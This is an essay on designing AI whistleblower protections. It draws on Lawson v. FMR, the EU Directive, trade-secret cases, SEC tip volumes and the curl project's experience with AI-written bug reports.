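In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered how broadly a loosely worded definition might apply. LexPlug's *Lawson v. FMR LLC* explains that the Fidelity mutual funds are public companies with no employees of their own. FMR, a private company, and its subsidiaries manage the funds. Jackie Lawson, a senior finance director at one subsidiary, had questioned how it accounted for the funds' costs. Jonathan Zang, who worked for another, had pointed out apparent mistakes in a draft document for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the National Law Review, both claimed that they lost their jobs for raising these concerns.

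The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars public companies, and any "officer, employee, contractor, subcontractor, or agent" of one, from retaliating against "an employee", but it doesn't specify whose employee. FMR argued that Congress meant only employees of the public company. The trial court let the claims go ahead, the appeals court sided with FMR, and the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court, six to three.

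Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that a contractor may not retaliate against its own employees. She relied mainly on the statute's text, presuming that "the operative language means what it appears to mean", as Hamilton and Waltemath quote her in *SOX whistleblower provision extends to public company’s private contractors*. She added that contractors seldom have the power to fire a public company's staff, so FMR's reading would make the ban on retaliation by contractors nearly pointless and leave almost nobody to protect in the mutual fund industry. She also noted that Congress passed the act after the collapse of Enron, whose outside accountants and lawyers were well placed to see the fraud. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas agreed about the text but did not join the parts of the opinion that relied on Congress's intent.

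Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, which Justices Anthony Kennedy and Samuel Alito joined, attacked the consequences of the majority's reading. The statute lists a public company's officers and employees alongside its contractors, so if it bars a contractor from punishing its own employees, it also bars a shop assistant at a public company from punishing anyone the assistant employs. SCOTUSblog describes Sotomayor's example of a babysitter who works for a Walmart employee and is fired after warning that the family's teenager has taken part in an online swindle. Under the majority's reading, the babysitter could bring a federal claim. She also imagined a cleaner at a small firm that serves a Starbucks, who reports that another client sent the firm a fraudulent invoice.

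Lawyers outside the court expected broad effects too. Knott's *Supreme Court Allows Employees of Private Contractors to Bring Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Retaliation* said the ruling could lead to lawsuits by outside counsel, accountants, cleaning services and others.

The majority thought the fear of claims by household workers was unwarranted, and noted that Congress could easily exclude them if it proved right. It also described limits that the plaintiffs and the government had suggested, such as reading "contractor" to cover only firms with a lasting business relationship, or requiring that the report concern the contractor's work for the public company. The majority didn't choose between these limits, because Lawson and Zang would have qualified under any of them.

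Lower courts soon set a limit. Leo Gibney worked for a consulting firm that served the drug maker Merck, and he complained that his employer was overbilling Merck. Later in 2014 a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed his claim, reasoning that the act concerns fraud by public companies on their shareholders, not fraud by a contractor on a public company. Other trial courts followed the same approach, and apparently no one has brought the hypothetical babysitter's lawsuit.

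These courts kept a broad definition of "employee" but limited what a protected report can be about. That was a sensible response to Sotomayor's examples, which sound absurd mainly because a teenager's fraud and a cleaning firm's invoice have nothing to do with shareholders. If an AI engineer's babysitter overheard him admit to faking a safety test, and he fired her for telling the attorney general, her claim would be unusual but would fit the purpose of an AI safety law.

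A limit on subject matter can also exclude important reports. If a labour vendor invents the labels that a developer uses to train its model to refuse dangerous requests, a worker who reveals this is reporting a contractor's fraud on its client, as Gibney did. A court that strictly applied the ruling in his case might dismiss her claim, even though the invented labels could make the model unsafe. An AI statute could avoid this by protecting reports of a specified danger, whoever caused it, but it would still leave out some dangers that the drafters didn't foresee.

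### Trade secrets

A broad law might also help thieves. A rival could encourage a contractor to copy documents and then claim the copying was preparation for a report. A foreign state could recruit a tester and count on the law to stop the developer from removing her.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-known theft of AI secrets without any such pretext. He copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with two companies in China. Prosecutors charged him in 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Even the narrowest whistleblower laws protect employees like him when they report a crime, but he reported nothing, so those laws were irrelevant to his case.

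Limiting who may receive a secret prevents abuse better than limiting who may report. The federal trade-secret immunity of 2016 protects anyone, not just employees, who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a violation, but it does not protect someone who sends the secret to a competitor.

The Directive protects people who go public if they first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, normally three months. They can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger. They can also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because officials are colluding with the wrongdoer.

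Requiring people to go to an authority first can still exclude someone with good reason to speak. A developer could release a dangerous model well within three months, and an employee may struggle to show that the danger was imminent when nobody can predict how soon someone will misuse the model. An American rule with no exceptions would be harsher, because it would leave her unprotected even if the regulator had lost her report or had nobody who could understand it.

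The Directive also doesn't hold people liable for obtaining information unless obtaining it was a crime in itself, such as trespass or hacking. This protects a data worker who copies a test result she is allowed to see, but not a stranger who breaks into the developer's servers. The Directive protects people who disclose a secret only if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An engineer who wants to prove that her employer faked one test therefore can't hand over all its training code.

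American courts have had to work out similar limits case by case, which can leave a whistleblower unsure for years whether copying a document was acceptable. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the Californian bank BofI, copied confidential documents before he sued the bank for retaliation in 2015. The bank sued him over the copying. A federal judge let him argue that his reasons for taking the documents protected him, and in 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million.

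A rule that information must be lawfully acquired is only as clear as the criminal law it relies on. An academic who jailbreaks a model can't be certain that a prosecutor wouldn't call this unauthorised access, so the rule might exclude her unless a safe harbor also covered her work.

Authorities must also protect the secrets they receive. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole unpublished company results, which traders used to make money. An AI regulator that held evidence about several developers' unreleased models would be an attractive target for a foreign state. Ganz and Koch want the agencies that receive reports to keep them confidential and to have enough technical expertise to assess them. The agencies should also have to store model weights and similar files on isolated systems, or inspect them at the developer's offices.

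### Dangerous technical detail

Someone who reports that a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent may have to include the instructions as evidence. If she posts them online, she spreads the danger she is warning about. Outsiders are more likely than employees to post such evidence, because they may not know where to send a report and may think nobody will believe them without proof.

People can publish a warning without the dangerous part. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, reported changing an AI model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be more poisonous. The scientists described the experiment but did not publish the list. However, they withheld it voluntarily, and their example is little evidence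 of how someone angry or in a hurry would act.

The law for US government employees is a useful model. They can generally disclose a substantial and specific danger to anyone, including a journalist, unless a statute or a secrecy order forbids it. If the information is secret, they are still protected if they take it to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that handles federal whistleblower complaints. The sensitivity of the information determines who may receive it, but any employee can report to these offices.

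An AI statute could protect general warnings more widely than disclosures of hazardous detail, which it would protect only when a person sends them securely to a designated office. It would have to define hazardous detail narrowly, perhaps as usable weapon instructions and unpatched software flaws. Otherwise developers might apply the label to any embarrassing test result.

Such a rule could still treat a careful person unfairly. An academic might remove the steps she thinks are dangerous and later learn that an expert can work them out from what remains. If she took reasonable care, she should keep her protection. A summary without the key details may also fail to convince anyone, so the office needs staff who can repeat her test.

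### Floods of reports at the SEC

The SEC's whistleblower programme is the best test of an open channel. Anyone who sends the SEC written information about a possible securities violation counts as a whistleblower, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). That includes investors, market observers and even competitors. If original information leads to penalties over $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10–30% of the money collected. About 38% of award recipients in fiscal year 2024 were outsiders.

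A few people also send the SEC a very large number of tips. The figures below come from its 2024 report and its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The same two individuals appear in all three years, and the last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | From two individuals | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
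| 2024 | About 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Under 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

Over the three years, these two people sent nearly half of all the tips. They account for the whole increase in 2024, when tips from everyone else fell slightly. But in 2025 everyone else sent over a third more tips than the year before, so the two don't account for all of the recent growth.

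The SEC can permanently bar someone from the programme, but only for making three or more award claims that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case. It barred one claimant in 2024 and five in 2025. Because the rule covers only award claims, it doesn't apply to someone who sends thousands of tips and never asks for an award.

The Directive has a more useful rule for this problem, which lets countries allow their authorities to close repetitive reports that contain no meaningful new information, and to deal with serious breaches first when many reports arrive at once. The authority still has to look at the content, however briefly, which matters because persistent people are sometimes right. Harry Markopolos, who worked for a competing investment firm, wrote to the SEC about Bernard Madoff several times between 2000 and 2008. A bar on outsiders, competitors or repeat reporters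 would have excluded him.

The SEC has still found useful information despite the flood of tips. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the latest fiscal year, up from 48 worth about $60 million in 2025. But awards usually come years after the tip, so we can't tell from these figures whether the recent increase in tips is causing staff to miss useful information now.

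A regulator that accepts complaints from the public will get many of them regardless of whom its whistleblower law protects. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the SEC received 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in the 2025 fiscal year, and that only about half were whistleblower tips.

### AI-written reports at curl

AI has made it much easier to write a plausible report. In 2019, the volunteers behind curl, a widely used free tool for transferring data, began paying people who discovered security flaws in it. *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), by the project's leader, Daniel Stenberg, reports that they had paid more than $90,000 for 81 real flaws by July 2025. By then, about 20% of that year's submissions were worthless AI-written text, and only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. At two submissions a week, that is two or three real flaws in about 50 reports. Stenberg suspected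 that AI had also written many of the other mistaken reports.

The project tried to keep the channel open. A slide from one of Stenberg's talks reads "We want everyone to be able to report issues". The software news site LWN describes three measures he tried. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

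At the end of January 2026, the curl project stopped paying bug bounties. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes its explanation that rewards gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith. The project still welcomed valid reports from anyone. It also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but soon moved it back, as *curl security moves again* (2026) announced.

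The reports' quality then improved sharply. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that submissions doubled after the return to HackerOne in March, while the share describing confirmed vulnerabilities rose to around 15–16%. Nearly every report now shows signs of AI assistance.

Ending the reward may have helped, but better AI tools were probably at least as important. In a poll Stenberg ran, people from dozens of other projects, including Linux and Firefox, described the same trend, and not all of those projects had recently stopped paying for reports. He now worries that volunteers won't be able to keep up with all the valid reports. Restricting who may report would reduce that workload only by turning away people who have found real flaws.

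An AI regulator could adopt a simpler way to screen reports from security work and require anyone who reports a flaw in a public model to name the version and give steps that reproduce the flaw. That requirement would be unfair to an insider who has seen a suppressed test result but can't run the test again.

### Open channels, open rewards and open protection

The experience of the SEC and curl shows the burden of accepting reports from anyone and paying for some of them, but not the burden of protecting anyone who reports from retaliation. That second burden arises only when someone claims to have suffered retaliation.

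Under the SEC's whistleblower programme, any individual can send a tip and apply for an award, but the retaliation clause applies only to employers. A separate rule forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC, so it also protects people who don't work for the company. In January 2024 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $18 million for making hundreds of clients sign settlements that stopped them from volunteering information to the SEC. GQG Partners paid $500,000, partly for restricting what 12 job candidates could disclose.

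Of the programme's rules, that one comes closest to an open definition of who is protected, and it has produced few cases. From the start of the programme in 2011 until September 2024, the SEC brought 32 enforcement actions over attempts to impede reporting and five over retaliation. These numbers exclude lawsuits that employees brought themselves, and the SEC may have overlooked many violations. Even so, 37 cases in 13 years is a much smaller burden than 25,000 tips in a single year.

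Protecting only people who report through a particular channel can increase the number of reports it receives. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the retaliation clause of the SEC whistleblower programme protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) suggests that the ruling partly explains that year's record number of tips. An AI law that protected people only after they wrote to a regulator would give a cautious engineer a reason to report there, even if her manager could fix the fault quickly.

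### What only a limit on persons can stop

Rules about conduct can't prevent weak lawsuits by honest people. Someone may properly report a reasonable concern and wrongly conclude that the developer punished her for it. The developer has to pay its lawyers even if it wins. The only sure way to reduce such claims is to let fewer people bring them.

Congress has accepted that drawback for people who work in dangerous industries. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. Those laws are a good precedent for a work-based definition, but airline passengers can't use them to challenge a ban from flying.

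For AI users, a legislature could limit claims according to what the developer did. Suing a critic or threatening to sue her is a deliberate act against one person, so letting anyone bring a claim over it would not overwhelm the courts. Developers close accounts in much larger numbers, so a legislature could offer most users a quick appeal and reserve lawsuits over closed accounts for people who had an agreement with the developer or had registered a research project. That limit would depend on who the user is, and it would exclude an amateur who found a serious flaw by accident and then lost her account.

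A foreign government could also send a regulator hundreds of false but plausible reports about an American developer under invented identities, and a penalty for lying would not reach the officials responsible. Requiring proof of identity would stop some of these reports, but it would also deter insiders who are afraid to give their names. Protecting anyone who raises a concern adds little to this problem, because an invented person cannot sue for retaliation.

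Penalties also come too late when someone steals a model's weights, since no court can retrieve every copy. Developers and regulators therefore have to vet people before giving them access. Excluding someone from a whistleblower law doesn't replace vetting, because she keeps her access and her knowledge. It may also make a leak more likely. A contractor who has no protection when she writes to the attorney general may decide that an anonymous post on a public forum is safer, and rivals and foreign governments can read that post too.
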